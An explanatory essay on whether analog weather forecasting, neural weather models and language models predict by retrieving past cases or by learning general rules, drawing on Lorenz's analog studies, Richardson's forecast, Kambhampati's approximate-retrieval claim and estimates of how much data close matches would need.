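# Analog Forecasting and Approximate Retrieval: Do Weather and Language Models Predict by Matching the Past?

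## How analog forecasts, AI weather models and language models make predictions

Analog forecasting predicts the weather from past weather. The forecaster searches old records for a day that closely resembles today (an *analog*) and uses the weather that followed it as the forecast. The forecaster does not need to know why the weather changes. Weather services used versions of this method until the middle of the twentieth century, when forecasts that computers calculate from the laws of physics began to replace it.

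This old idea may also describe two newer kinds of predictor, AI weather models and language models. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather, and their forecasts for the coming days now rival those of physics-based models. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Some researchers hold that a language model reconstructs likely continuations from its training text rather than reasoning from principles, a view called *approximate retrieval*. Others have described AI weather models in similar terms. Judging these claims requires knowing how each kind of system makes predictions.

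### States, trajectories and chaos

The *state* of a system is the values of all its variables at one instant. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (2005) points out in *The Essence of Chaos* that the atmosphere's variables are familiar ones, such as temperature, wind, humidity and pressure. Each of these differs from place to place, so a full description of the state is an enormous list of numbers. One can picture the list as a single point in a space with one dimension for every number. As the weather changes, the point moves and traces a path called a *trajectory*.

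Trajectories do not visit every part of this space. Lorenz imagines a giant creature that reaches down from outer space and stirs the atmosphere with a paddle. Pressures and winds swing violently at first, but after a few weeks friction and other damping have removed the swings. Ordinary weather resumes, though in a different sequence than if the creature had never come. The states that the system settles into, and then keeps moving among, make up its *attractor*. Everything a forecaster normally sees is on or very near the attractor.

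*Chaos* occurs when a system follows a fixed rule but small differences in its starting state grow until they dominate. Lorenz gives an example that can be run on a pocket calculator: choose a constant c, start from any number between −c and c, square it, subtract c, and repeat. With c = 1.9, sequences starting at 0.5 and 0.501 stay within 0.02 of each other for four steps. After twelve steps, one is at 0.04 and the other at −1.68. The rule involves no chance, but prediction fails because nobody can measure a starting point with unlimited precision.

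### The analog method in steps

Suppose a record holds the states x₁, x₂, …, x_M at equal intervals of time, and x_M is today's. In the formulation of Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, the method comes down to this:

1. Describe today's state as a list of numbers.
2. Choose a distance, which is a rule for how far apart two states are, and a tolerance ε.
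3. Search the library (the stored record of past states) for a state x_k with |x_k − x_M| ≤ ε. Leave out the last few days, which resemble today only because they have just happened.
4. Read off what followed. The forecast for T steps ahead is x_{k+T}. If the search turns up several analogs, combine their continuations, for instance by averaging.

A toy example shows how much a forecast depends on the early steps. A weather station has a barometer and a library of four past days. The pressure is 1004 hectopascals (hPa) today and was 1010 yesterday.

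| Past day | Pressure the day before | Pressure that day | Pressure the day after | Distance from today, one reading | Distance from today, two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1019 | 1021 | 1023 | 17 | 19.2 |
| B | 1011 | 1005 | 998 | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 997 | 1003 | 1010 | 1 | 13.0 |
| D | 1003 | 996 | 1001 | 8 | 10.6 |

If the forecaster describes the state by the current reading alone, B and C tie as the best analogs. The pressure fell to 998 hPa after B and rose to 1010 hPa after C. The average of these two outcomes is 1004 hPa, a forecast of no change, although the pressure changed by 7 hPa both times. This forecast fails because a single reading doesn't show whether the pressure is falling or rising. If the forecaster adds yesterday's reading as a second number and measures ordinary straight-line distance, B is by far the nearest day and the forecast is 998 hPa.

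One could also copy the change that followed B, a fall of 7 hPa, and forecast 997 hPa. Copying changes can produce forecasts outside the recorded range, whereas copying or averaging the recorded pressures in this library always gives a value from 998 to 1023 hPa.

Even a close analog gives a useful forecast for only a limited time. It differs from today's state by a small error δ₀, which in a chaotic system grows roughly as δ₀e^(λT), where λ measures how fast neighboring trajectories separate. The forecast stays within an acceptable error Δ for a time of about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, a match ten times closer extends the forecast by only a fixed number of days. Cecconi and colleagues argue that the scarcity of close analogs is a bigger obstacle than chaos. When Lorenz searched the records in the 1960s, he found hardly any close analogs of the whole atmosphere.

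### From matching maps to solving equations

Before computers, forecasters did much of the matching from memory. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a chapter named after the 1922 book it discusses, the historian of forecasting Peter Lynch writes that forecasters during the First World War relied on experience, memory of similar patterns and a "menagerie of empirical rules". In London, Colonel E. Gold's 1919 index sorted old weather maps into categories, so that a forecaster could find the ones that looked like the current map and see what had followed.

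The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the 1922 book, and its preface begins with Gold's index. He acknowledged that the index was convenient, since it required no troublesome calculation and the past atmosphere served as "a full-scale working model of its present self". But he doubted that a catalogue of past weather would contain today's map, and he drew a comparison with astronomy. The Nautical Almanac, the tables of sun, moon and planets that navigators rely on, is extremely accurate, yet a particular arrangement of stars, planets and satellites never occurs twice. Astronomers therefore calculate from laws of motion instead of looking up an earlier sky. Richardson added that the approximate repetition of past weather plainly did not last, since three days ahead was about the limit for forecasts in the British Isles.

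The comparison shows that accurate prediction does not require the past to repeat itself. How often the weather repeats closely enough to be useful is a separate question about quantities of data. Richardson's alternative was to forecast from differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity is changing. The Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes had already set out the plan in 1904, which was to determine the present state of the atmosphere accurately enough and then apply the physical laws by which one state develops from another.

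Richardson's own trial failed. Working by hand from observations of 20 May 1910, he calculated a pressure change of 145 hPa in six hours, about a hundred times too large. Lynch compares the error to watching a wave rise at one meter per second and extending that rate over the six hours between low and high tide, which would predict a rise of more than 20 kilometers. Richardson had likewise computed a momentary rate of change, in a state full of fast oscillations that hardly matter for the weather, and extended it over six hours. According to Lorenz, small errors in the wind measurements had put the estimated state off the attractor, and the equations produced the violent swings that would follow from such a state. An analog forecast cannot go wrong in this way, because it returns only weather that has occurred. Equations carry forward whatever state they are given, which is why Richardson's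 forecast failed but also why the Almanac can handle weather that no one has seen.

Analog forecasting had its most famous trial in June 1944, when Irving Krick, who led the American forecasters for the Normandy landings, looked for similar past weather at the same time of year. According to the Met Office, the British weather service, this method worked well in continental climates but much less well for British weather. As Scientific American's *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast* recounts, the Americans' analogs indicated fine weather for the planned date of 5 June, while two British teams forecast storms. The British teams were right, and General Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day. The creators of the analog system later claimed to have identified the break in the weather that made the landings possible. A historical review described on the American Meteorological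 Society's blog found that the system did pick up the change in large-scale airflow that brought the break, but that the forecast was "overoptimistic". Eos (2020), a magazine of earth and space science, calls analog forecasting crucial to the planning of D-Day, although the analog forecast for 5 June was wrong.

Equations prevailed once computers could solve them. At Princeton in the 1940s and 1950s, Jule Charney, John von Neumann and their colleagues succeeded where Richardson had failed. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, attribute this to faster algorithms, electronic computers and, above all, simplified equations that left out the fast oscillations. The group ran its first computer forecasts in 1950, and national weather services adopted the method within a few years, although experienced forecasters using maps still did better at first. Lorenz remarks that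 Charney's equations could not have detected the creature with the paddle. They treated states on the attractor about correctly and others wrongly, but that was enough for forecasts of a day or two, so a rule of change can predict well without being right everywhere.

### Lorenz's test of statistical forecasting

Statistical forecasting, a third approach, used past observations and no physics, but it summarized the observations in a formula instead of searching them for a match. In the linear version, a forecaster might predict tomorrow's temperature in New York as a constant, plus a second constant times today's temperature in Chicago, plus a third times yesterday's humidity in St. Louis, and so on. The forecaster used standard procedures to find the constants that best fitted the record.

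Lorenz took over a project of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1950s. After examining such formulas for a year, he concluded that they reproduced numerically what forecasters had long done by reading maps, which was to move each weather system along at a speed between its previous speed and its normal one. Some of his colleagues disagreed. They read a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener as showing that linear formulas could do as well as any other method, including those based on physics.

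At a meeting in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1956, Lorenz proposed a test of the claim that linear formulas could forecast as well as any other method. He would have a computer generate a long stretch of artificial weather from nonlinear equations, treat the output as observations, and fit the best linear formulas to it. Running the program again would forecast this weather perfectly, so the claim could hold only if the linear formulas were perfect too.

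Lorenz had difficulty producing suitable artificial weather with his much reduced model of the atmosphere, which eventually had twelve variables. His early runs settled into a steady state and were useless. He then obtained a solution that repeated in a regular cycle, but a linear formula could predict it perfectly by giving each variable its value from one cycle earlier. When a system repeats exactly, looking up its past predicts it as well as knowing the laws that govern it. The artificial weather stopped repeating only when he let the heating vary with longitude as well as latitude. Linear forecasts of this weather were, in his words, "far from perfect", and Emanuel (2011), in the biographical memoir *Edward Norton Lorenz*, calls them mediocre.

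The result showed only that linear formulas predict less accurately than the true rule in one artificial atmosphere. It left open how well a more flexible method might do with the same data. But the design was good, because it tested a method that used only the past record in a world whose true rule the experimenter knew.

Lorenz discovered chaos through the same runs. To look at one stretch more closely, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. When he came back from coffee about an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The printout had rounded the numbers to three decimal places, and the tiny difference had doubled about every four days until it dominated the results. Lorenz realized that if the real atmosphere behaved like this, long-range forecasting would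 be impossible. Emanuel dates the episode to 1961, but Lorenz recalls describing it at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960, so it probably happened a little earlier.

### How weather models step forward

A physics-based model of today still follows the plan of Bjerknes and Richardson. It holds the state as values on a three-dimensional grid. From these the equations give the rate at which every value is changing, which one can write as G(x). The computer multiplies the rates by a short interval δt, usually some minutes, and adds the result to the current values:

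x(t+δt) ≈ x(t) + δt · G(x(t))

Real models use more elaborate arithmetic but follow the same principle, repeating the calculation many times to forecast days ahead. The model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran in late 1991 already had five million variables, by Lorenz's count. Models represent individual clouds and other things too small for the grid with approximate formulas. Modelers tune these formulas partly to observations, so even this kind of forecast doesn't rely on physics alone.

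Observations are patchy, so weather centers have to calculate the starting state. They take a short forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it toward the new measurements. A *reanalysis* does this for the past, using a single version of the model throughout, to produce a complete and consistent history of the atmosphere. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the same European center.

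Lorenz observed that if the rules of the old map-reading forecasters had given a unique prediction in any conceivable situation, they would have amounted to a dynamical system in their own right. An AI weather model meets that condition. It is a neural network F that takes in the state at one time and puts out the state some hours later, usually 6 to 24:

x(t+Δt) = F(x(t))

Some versions of F take two successive states as input. Nobody programs the equations of motion into F. Forty years of reanalysis at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states, nearly all with a recorded successor. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, its *parameters*, to reduce the average squared difference between F(x(t)) and the state that came next. To forecast ten days ahead, the network applies F to today's state and then repeatedly to its own output, for forty steps in total.

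In 2020, Eos reported on a neural network from Rice University that learned from maps of atmospheric circulation which patterns come before heat waves and cold spells. A researcher outside the team said that it brought analog forecasting "back to life". Once trained, however, the network has no library of past weather to search when it makes a prediction. Whatever it retains of past weather is in its parameters. These might contain something like a compressed library or something like a law of how weather changes, and we can't tell which from the training procedure alone.

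### How language models continue a text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "The cold front passed and the temperature", a good model gives "fell" and "dropped" high probabilities and "sang" a probability near zero. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

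A language model is first trained on text that people have already written. The computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next at each position more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of −log p(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the one that followed. Developers then train current chatbots further on example answers and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters according to a score for a whole answer, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The description of a language model as learning only from recorded text therefore fits the first stage better than the later ones.

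AI weather models and language models both learn from recorded sequences to predict what comes next, and both make longer predictions by taking their own output as input. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for later steps. A misplaced storm on day two distorts the forecast for day three, and a wrong number in the second line of a calculation remains in the input for every later line unless the model corrects it.

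Weather and text are different kinds of data, though. A weather state consists of continuous quantities, and two states with nearly the same values usually develop alike for a day or so. Two nearly identical texts can continue very differently, because a single token such as "not" can reverse what should follow. This makes it much harder to define a close analog of a sentence. The weather also obeys physical laws that scientists know independently of any forecast, so a physicist can check whether a network's output is consistent with them. No comparable law governs text in general, although some kinds of text, such as arithmetic and computer code, have exact rules.

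The training data differ just as much. An AI weather model trains on a few decades of global weather, in which each state closely resembles the one six hours before. A language model may train on trillions of tokens, including textbooks, arguments, jokes and worked solutions to exam problems. Developers of weather models can hold back the most recent years for testing. It is harder to keep test text separate from training text, because a question written after the training data were collected may still be a near copy of an older one in the data.

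## What the retrieval claim says and what would count against it

### Approximate retrieval in language models

The best-known version of the retrieval claim comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". The retrieval is approximate because a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word from probabilities, whereas a database returns each record exactly as it was stored. The model may reproduce a famous sentence perfectly, garble a less famous one, or produce a sentence that nobody has written. Kambhampati attributes both the apparent creativity of language models and their *hallucinations* (fluent but false statements) to this mixing and matching.

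Kambhampati also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. In the classic version, a computer counts how often each word followed that sequence in a collection of text. He reckons that the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3,001-gram model. The comparison describes the input and output accurately but leaves open how the model gets from one to the other. Counting would be useless at that length, because hardly any 3,000-word passage occurs twice and a new one would have no counts. A language model gives sensible probabilities for new passages, so it must have some way of treating different passages as alike, and the dispute is over how it does this.

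Kambhampati contrasts retrieval with "principled" reasoning, which can establish from first principles that an answer is correct, unlike a hunch that usually works. He sees nothing in the way developers train or use language models to suggest that the models reason this way, since reasoning often requires a long search through possibilities and the training only rewards likely text. In his 2024 talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, he also argues that a language model takes the same time on each token however hard the problem is, and that it guesses as quickly at a question no algorithm can answer as at a trivial one.

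He argues that correct answers don't show whether a model is reasoning or retrieving, because it is hard to tell a solved problem from a remembered one. His example is the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" Interviewers may have learned something about a candidate's reasoning the first time they asked it, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions. A language model has been trained on far more of these lists than any candidate has read. His group therefore disguised the names of actions and objects in planning problems, which should hinder retrieval but not reasoning, and GPT-4's success rate collapsed.

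GPT-4 could have passed that test, which would have counted against the claim. Another of Kambhampati's arguments is much harder to refute. Kambhampati allows that enough *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of one task, might make a model good at planning problems, but says this would only convert planning into retrieval from memory. Unless someone then repeats a test like the one with disguised names, success and failure both count as retrieval.

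An older description of language models is the *stochastic parrot*, where "stochastic" means involving chance. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms tend to combine but "without any reference to meaning". They were writing about the risks of ever larger models, and they urged developers to select and document their training data instead of using everything on the web. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender calls the phrase one of several attempts to "make vivid" what the models do when they generate text.

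The definition combines a claim about stitching with a claim about meaning, and one can be true without the other. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without understanding numbers. Similarly, an AI weather model could have learned a correct rule for how rain develops without knowing what rain is. Evidence about whether a model relies on stored cases or general rules therefore bears on the claim about stitching, but not on the claim about meaning.

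### Kambhampati on reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*. Such models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues called earlier language models "approximate retrievers" but thought that OpenAI had trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner". o1 had solved many disguised planning problems of a kind that had defeated its predecessors. They also noted that o1 could vary how much computation it spent on a question. This flexibility weakens the argument from time, which applies fully only when a model answers at once. A model that writes ten thousand tokens before answering does about ten thousand times as much computation as one that writes a single token.

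About six months later the same group was more skeptical. In the training that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, the model produces many candidate solutions with intermediate steps, an external checker marks which final answers are right, and further training makes the successful sequences more probable. In their terms, this *compiles* the checker's signal into the model's parameters. Afterward, the model solves in a few tries problems that would earlier have taken many guesses and an outside check.

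They also object to calling the intermediate text "thoughts". Their evidence includes small models that other researchers trained on the recorded steps of standard search algorithms. Many of the steps these models wrote broke the algorithm's rules, even when the final answer was right. That is a good reason not to trust the text as a record of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of retrieval, since a model could reach an answer by a sound internal method and still describe that method badly.

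By July 2026, Kambhampati's working hypothesis was again approximate retrieval, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared their intermediate text to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter if they help recall something useful. He said that most of the time the models are probably absorbing enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, rather than learning the algorithm a problem requires.

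Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the whole point is that the model reasons as a human would. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Nobody had written that proof before, so the model cannot have copied it whole. It may have combined known techniques in a new order, applied general rules of inference, or both, as mathematicians do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) grants that models with only the first stage of training might be stochastic parrots, but argues that reasoning models are crucially different, though still short of full human reasoning.

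### The weather versions

In meteorology the claim has appeared mostly in interviews and news reports. Jonathan Weyn built an early AI weather model as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, using 40 years of weather data. Hickey, in *AI could make weather forecasts more accurate. Here's how*, quotes Weyn as saying that machine learning is "essentially doing a glorified version of pattern recognition". On this account, the model recognizes a typical pattern and predicts that it will evolve as such patterns usually do.

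"Typical" and "usually" suggest a summary of many past days rather than a search for one. Weyn also said that the trained model finds relationships between variables that physics equations cannot supply, and such a relationship is more like a rule than a stored day. After the first step, the model works from its own output, a state that no archive contains exactly. So the famous phrase is compatible with quite different accounts of what the model does.

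MPR News' *Is AI coming to a weather forecast near you?* (2023), written by a forecaster with four decades of experience, claimed more specifically that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, "uses historical data analogs." It contrasted this with the usual practice of feeding current conditions into a model. Taken literally, this is wrong, because GraphCast starts from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier and does not search an archive. The claim could be true only in a looser sense, if training has stored something equivalent to analogs in the model's parameters.

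Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* (2024) likewise suggested that AI models may detect a resemblance between today's weather and past events and forecast from the pattern. The article also reported a testable expectation from Kim Wood, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Arizona. Wood thought the models would be best at the events most common in their training data and might struggle with rare or unprecedented ones, such as the 60 inches of rain that Hurricane Harvey dropped on parts of Texas in 2017.

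### A machine that only looks things up

Philosophers discussed an extreme case of retrieval long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine for passing a typed conversation test of fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into that time. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine seems intelligent from the outside, but Block argued that it has no intelligence, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

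But nobody could build the machine. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a similar table that pairs every possible conversation history with a next response. The table is finite because conversations are finite, but its size grows exponentially with their length, and it would not fit inside the observable universe.

A rough calculation shows that a language model that responds well to new passages can't be a lookup table of exact matches. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible passages of 100 tokens. A training collection of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible passages are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those in the collection. The approximate retrieval claim avoids this objection because it allows near matches and lets the model rebuild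 an answer instead of copying it. Each allowance makes it harder to say what the claim excludes.

### Simple descriptions and empty ones

Critics often argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the *redescription fallacy*. A piano can be described as a set of hammers hitting strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. Critics also need to give evidence that a system with this kind of mechanism cannot reason.

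*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* assumes that a language model implements a *Markov kernel* of finite order, a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to the next token based on a limited stretch of preceding text. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning correspond to statistical regularities. But a program that adds two numbers correctly and prints the sum one digit at a time also fits this definition, and it follows the rules of addition. Calling a predictor a Markov kernel therefore doesn't tell us whether it has learned the rules. Millière and Buckner's reply removes a bad argument against reasoning but gives no evidence that language models reason.

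Retrieval can become an equally empty label. Suppose a record holds two measurements: y was 3 when x was 1, and y was 5 when x was 2. The straight line through them is y = 2x + 1, which predicts 21 when x is 10. One can also write this prediction as a combination of the two recorded outcomes:

9 × 5 − 8 × 3 = 21

Written this way, the predictor appears to look up its stored cases, but it is still the same straight line and applies to any x. A theorem that rewrites trained neural networks as sums over their training examples raises the same difficulty.

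If "retrieval" covers every prediction derived from past examples, it covers this line and also the laws of planetary motion, which Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations. A network would then be retrieving whether it forecast unprecedented storms perfectly or failed at all of them, so no experiment could count against the claim. A testable version has to name something that a retrieving system would do badly or differently.

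### Five readings of what a predictor does

The phrases "pattern matching" and "approximate retrieval" can refer to at least three different processes:

- *Replay* copies what followed the single most similar stored case. This is analog forecasting in its simplest form.
- *Blending* averages what followed several similar cases, with more weight on the closer ones. No weight is negative, which excludes the straight line above.
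- *Recombination* matches parts and joins them. A forecast might draw on one past day for the North Atlantic and another for Siberia, and a paragraph might join an opening from one document to an argument from another. The whole can be new though every part is familiar.

The main alternative to retrieval is a *transition rule*, a general rule for predicting how any admissible state will change, including states unlike those on record. The rule need not be exact or take the form of an equation, and a network can learn it from examples.

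A fifth possibility is a *patchwork* of task-specific shortcuts. A pupil who multiplies whenever a word problem contains "each" and subtracts whenever it contains "left" isn't recalling old problems, but hasn't learned to reason about quantities either. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles using such surface-level shortcuts. A weather model might similarly learn that a certain pressure pattern over warm water means a strengthening storm, without representing the cause. Evidence against retrieval is therefore not necessarily evidence that a model has learned a general rule.

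The barometer from the toy example shows why ordinary cases seldom separate these readings. With 1010 hPa yesterday and 1004 today, replay picks day B and forecasts 998. A crude transition rule, that tomorrow's change will equal today's, also gives 998. Suppose instead that the pressure was 990 yesterday and is 980 today, lower than anything in the library. The nearest day is D, so replay forecasts 1001. Blending gives a forecast between 998 and 1023, whatever the weights. The rule gives 970. The rule may well be wrong, as it would have been on day D, when the pressure fell and then recovered. But the forecasts differ by about 30 hPa, so the next day's pressure will show which was closer.

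### What each reading predicts

The table sets out what one should observe if a predictor works in each of the five ways.

| Observation | Replay | Blending | Recombination | Patchwork of shortcuts | Transition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill as the nearest training case gets farther away | Falls steadily | Falls, but more slowly where several cases surround the new one | Follows the distance to the nearest matching parts, not to the nearest whole case | Holds while a shortcut's cue is reliable, then may fail suddenly | Changes little wherever the learned rule remains accurate |
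| Gain from more data | Slow in a complex system, since close whole matches are rare | Slow for the same reason, though averaging reduces noise | Faster, since parts recur more often than wholes | Uneven, as training adds shortcuts for particular kinds of case | Large until the data pin down the rule, then small |
| Performance on absent cases | Returns an old outcome | Stays within the range of old outcomes and misses extremes | Good if the parts are familiar, poor if a part is itself new | Good on some cases and poor on others that seem no harder | Good, if the rule still holds there |
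| Response to small changes of input | None, then a jump when a different case becomes the nearest | Gradual, following the shift in weights | Mainly in the parts that match differently | Large if the change affects a cue, even an irrelevant one | The same as in the real system or problem |
| Internal computation | Stored cases and a way of selecting one | Stored cases and similarity weights | Stored fragments and a way of joining them | Many narrow mechanisms with little in common | A shared mechanism that tracks the relevant variables across many cases |

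The predictions for replay and blending assume that the predictor copies recorded outcomes. If it copied recorded changes instead, it would add D's rise of 5 hPa to the 980 hPa day's pressure and forecast 985 hPa, which is still far from 970 hPa.

A drop in skill as cases get further from the training data is weak evidence of retrieval by itself, because a network that learns a rule will also usually be less accurate where it has few examples. The result also depends on how distance is measured, as in the barometer example. Comparing matches for whole cases with matches for their parts is more informative. If a weather model forecasts well when no past global map is close to the current one but every region has a close match somewhere in the record, the model can't be replaying whole maps, though it could still be recombining parts of them.

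For cases absent from the record, a correct forecast is more informative than a failed one, because a failure can have many causes. A predictor that can only average recorded outcomes cannot forecast a record-breaking value, so a correct forecast of one rules out that kind of averaging. Mariana Clare of the European weather center and Rémi Lam, one of GraphCast's creators, both said the model was weaker at forecasting the intensity of storms and rainfall, as one would expect if it worked by retrieval. But Scientific American gives the model's coarse grid as the likely cause. The grid points are about 28 kilometers apart, while gusts and downpours happen on the scale of neighborhoods, so a physics-based model on the same grid would have similar trouble.

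Testing a model with small changes to its input requires knowing how its output should change. In a planning problem, renaming the blocks should change only the names in the answer. In the atmosphere, a tiny change in today's state should eventually produce different weather, so a forecast that never responds to small changes is unrealistic even if it is accurate for the first few days.

Evidence about a model's internal computation is the most direct, for the reason Block gave, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because the model's millions or billions of parameters are not labeled as stored cases or rules. A single model may also work in several of these ways. It might recite the opening of the Gettysburg Address, recombine stock phrases in a cover letter, and apply something close to a general rule when it adds two numbers.

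## How much past data matching would need, and when matching becomes a model

The barometer library held four days, while forty years of reanalysis hold tens of thousands of global states. A forecaster who copies the past can use those states only if the current weather closely resembles one of them. Lorenz searched for such close matches in a 1969 study.

### Lorenz's search for analogs

Lorenz's library covered the Northern Hemisphere twice a day from 1963 to 1967. Each state consisted of the heights at which the air pressure falls to 850, 500 and 200 hPa at 1,003 grid points, a total of 3,009 numbers. Together, these heights show the large-scale pattern of highs, lows and winds. Lorenz compared over 400,000 pairs of states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis that Lorenz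 supervised, reports that the closest pair still differed by more than half as much as an average pair. In his abstract, Lorenz described "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". He estimated that it would take 140 years of data to find a pair only half as different as the average.

Lorenz wanted to measure how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere rather than make forecasts, because skeptics suspected that estimates from computer models described only the models. When two past states were nearly alike, he could treat the second as the first plus a small error and measure how fast they separated. The differences between his best pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, doubling in about eight days.

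These differences were already large, and large errors grow more slowly than small ones, since two states can hardly differ by more than two randomly chosen days do. To estimate the growth of very small errors, Lorenz assumed a quadratic formula:

dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E_max)

Here E is the error and E_max its ceiling. A very small error grows at the full rate a, and an error at half the ceiling grows at half that rate. The formula gave a doubling time of 2.5 days for very small errors. This is consistent with the eight-day doubling time for the best pairs if their errors had already reached about 70% of the ceiling, so the 2.5-day figure is extrapolated far below the errors Lorenz observed. Cecconi and colleagues note that Lorenz knew this and saw no way to measure the true rate without better analogs.

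Dockery repeated the study with a rotating pan of water, heated at the rim and cooled at the center. The flow has a jet stream and eddies much like the atmosphere's. Dockery found no truly good analogs among about a hundred photographs of the surface either. Since the pan is the same all the way round, Dockery could also rotate one photograph relative to another to find the best match. This greatly increased the number of comparisons but did not produce more good analogs.

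### Why close analogs are rare

Good analogs must exist somewhere in a long enough record. Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system confined to a limited range of states will return as close as one likes to almost any earlier state, and the result extends to systems moving on an attractor. Mark Kac later proved, in what is now called Kac's lemma, that the mean time between visits to a set of states is the inverse of the fraction of time the system spends there. If the weather is in a certain set of states on one day in a thousand, its visits are on average a thousand days apart.

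Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, use the lemma to argue that more data often cannot make prediction by matching work. Let D be the attractor dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the system's long-run states vary. A region that extends over a fraction ε of the full range in each direction contains about ε^D of the states, so the mean wait for a return to it is about ε^(−D) steps. With ε = 5% and D = 10, the wait is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, steps. At one step a day, that is 28 billion years, twice the age of the universe.

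This calculation doesn't depend on whether the system is chaotic. Cecconi and colleagues tested a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised in 1996, a ring of variables that stand for the weather around a circle of latitude. It was chaotic with both 20 and 21 variables, but with the settings they chose, the attractor dimension was about 6.6 with 20 variables and only 3.1 with 21. They readily found analogs within a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size in the 21-variable system. In the 20-variable system, even ten million states gave matches no closer than about a hundredth of the attractor's size. The attractor dimension, or number of independent directions, therefore matters more than the number of variables, so describing the atmosphere with millions of variables does not by itself make matching impractical.

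In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated how long a library the real atmosphere would require. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, restate the argument, which has four steps:

1. Let α be the chance that two randomly chosen states agree, within the tolerance, in one independent direction.
2. The chance that they agree in all D directions is then α^D.
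3. The chance that none of L independent past states matches today's is (1 − α^D)^L.
4. For a 95% chance of at least one match, this must be below 0.05, so L > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α^D), which is close to 3/α^D.

Van den Dool concluded that it would take a library of the order of 10³⁰ years to find two states that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. A calculation with round numbers gives a similar figure. If α is one fifth, the number of independent directions D is 45, and a year supplies about 100 independent states, then the library needs 3/α^D, or about 8 × 10³¹, states, which is nearly 10³⁰ years of data. With the same α, forty years of data would be enough to match about four directions, though Van den Dool himself judged that 10 to 100 years would allow matches in only two or three.

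Van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years is far longer than Lorenz's 140 because van den Dool required a much closer match. Lorenz was looking for one pair of states half as different as the average pair, while van den Dool was looking for a match so close that the instruments could not tell the two states apart.

These figures are averages. Catherine Nicolis found in 1998 that the waiting time for an analog varies widely from one state to another, according to Platzer and colleagues. Some days therefore have much better matches than others, and a forecaster who copied whole past states would do better on those days.

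### How slowly a larger library helps

The distance from today's state to its k-th best analog follows a simple approximate law, which Platzer and colleagues derive. A library of L independent states has about L × r^d of them within distance r of today's, where d is the attractor dimension near that state and distances are in suitable units. Setting this number equal to k gives

r ≈ (k/L)^(1/d)

To halve the distance, the library must grow by a factor of 2^d.

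| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the distance | Reduction in distance if the data double | Distance to the 40th-best analog, compared with the 2nd-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 29% | 4.5 times as far |
| 20 | About a million times as much | 3.4% | 1.16 times as far |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ times as much | 1.4% | 1.06 times as far |

In high dimensions, the fortieth-best analog matches the current state almost as well as the second-best, but both match it poorly. A forecaster can therefore average many analogs to reduce noise without making the matches much worse, but all of them are still far from the current state.

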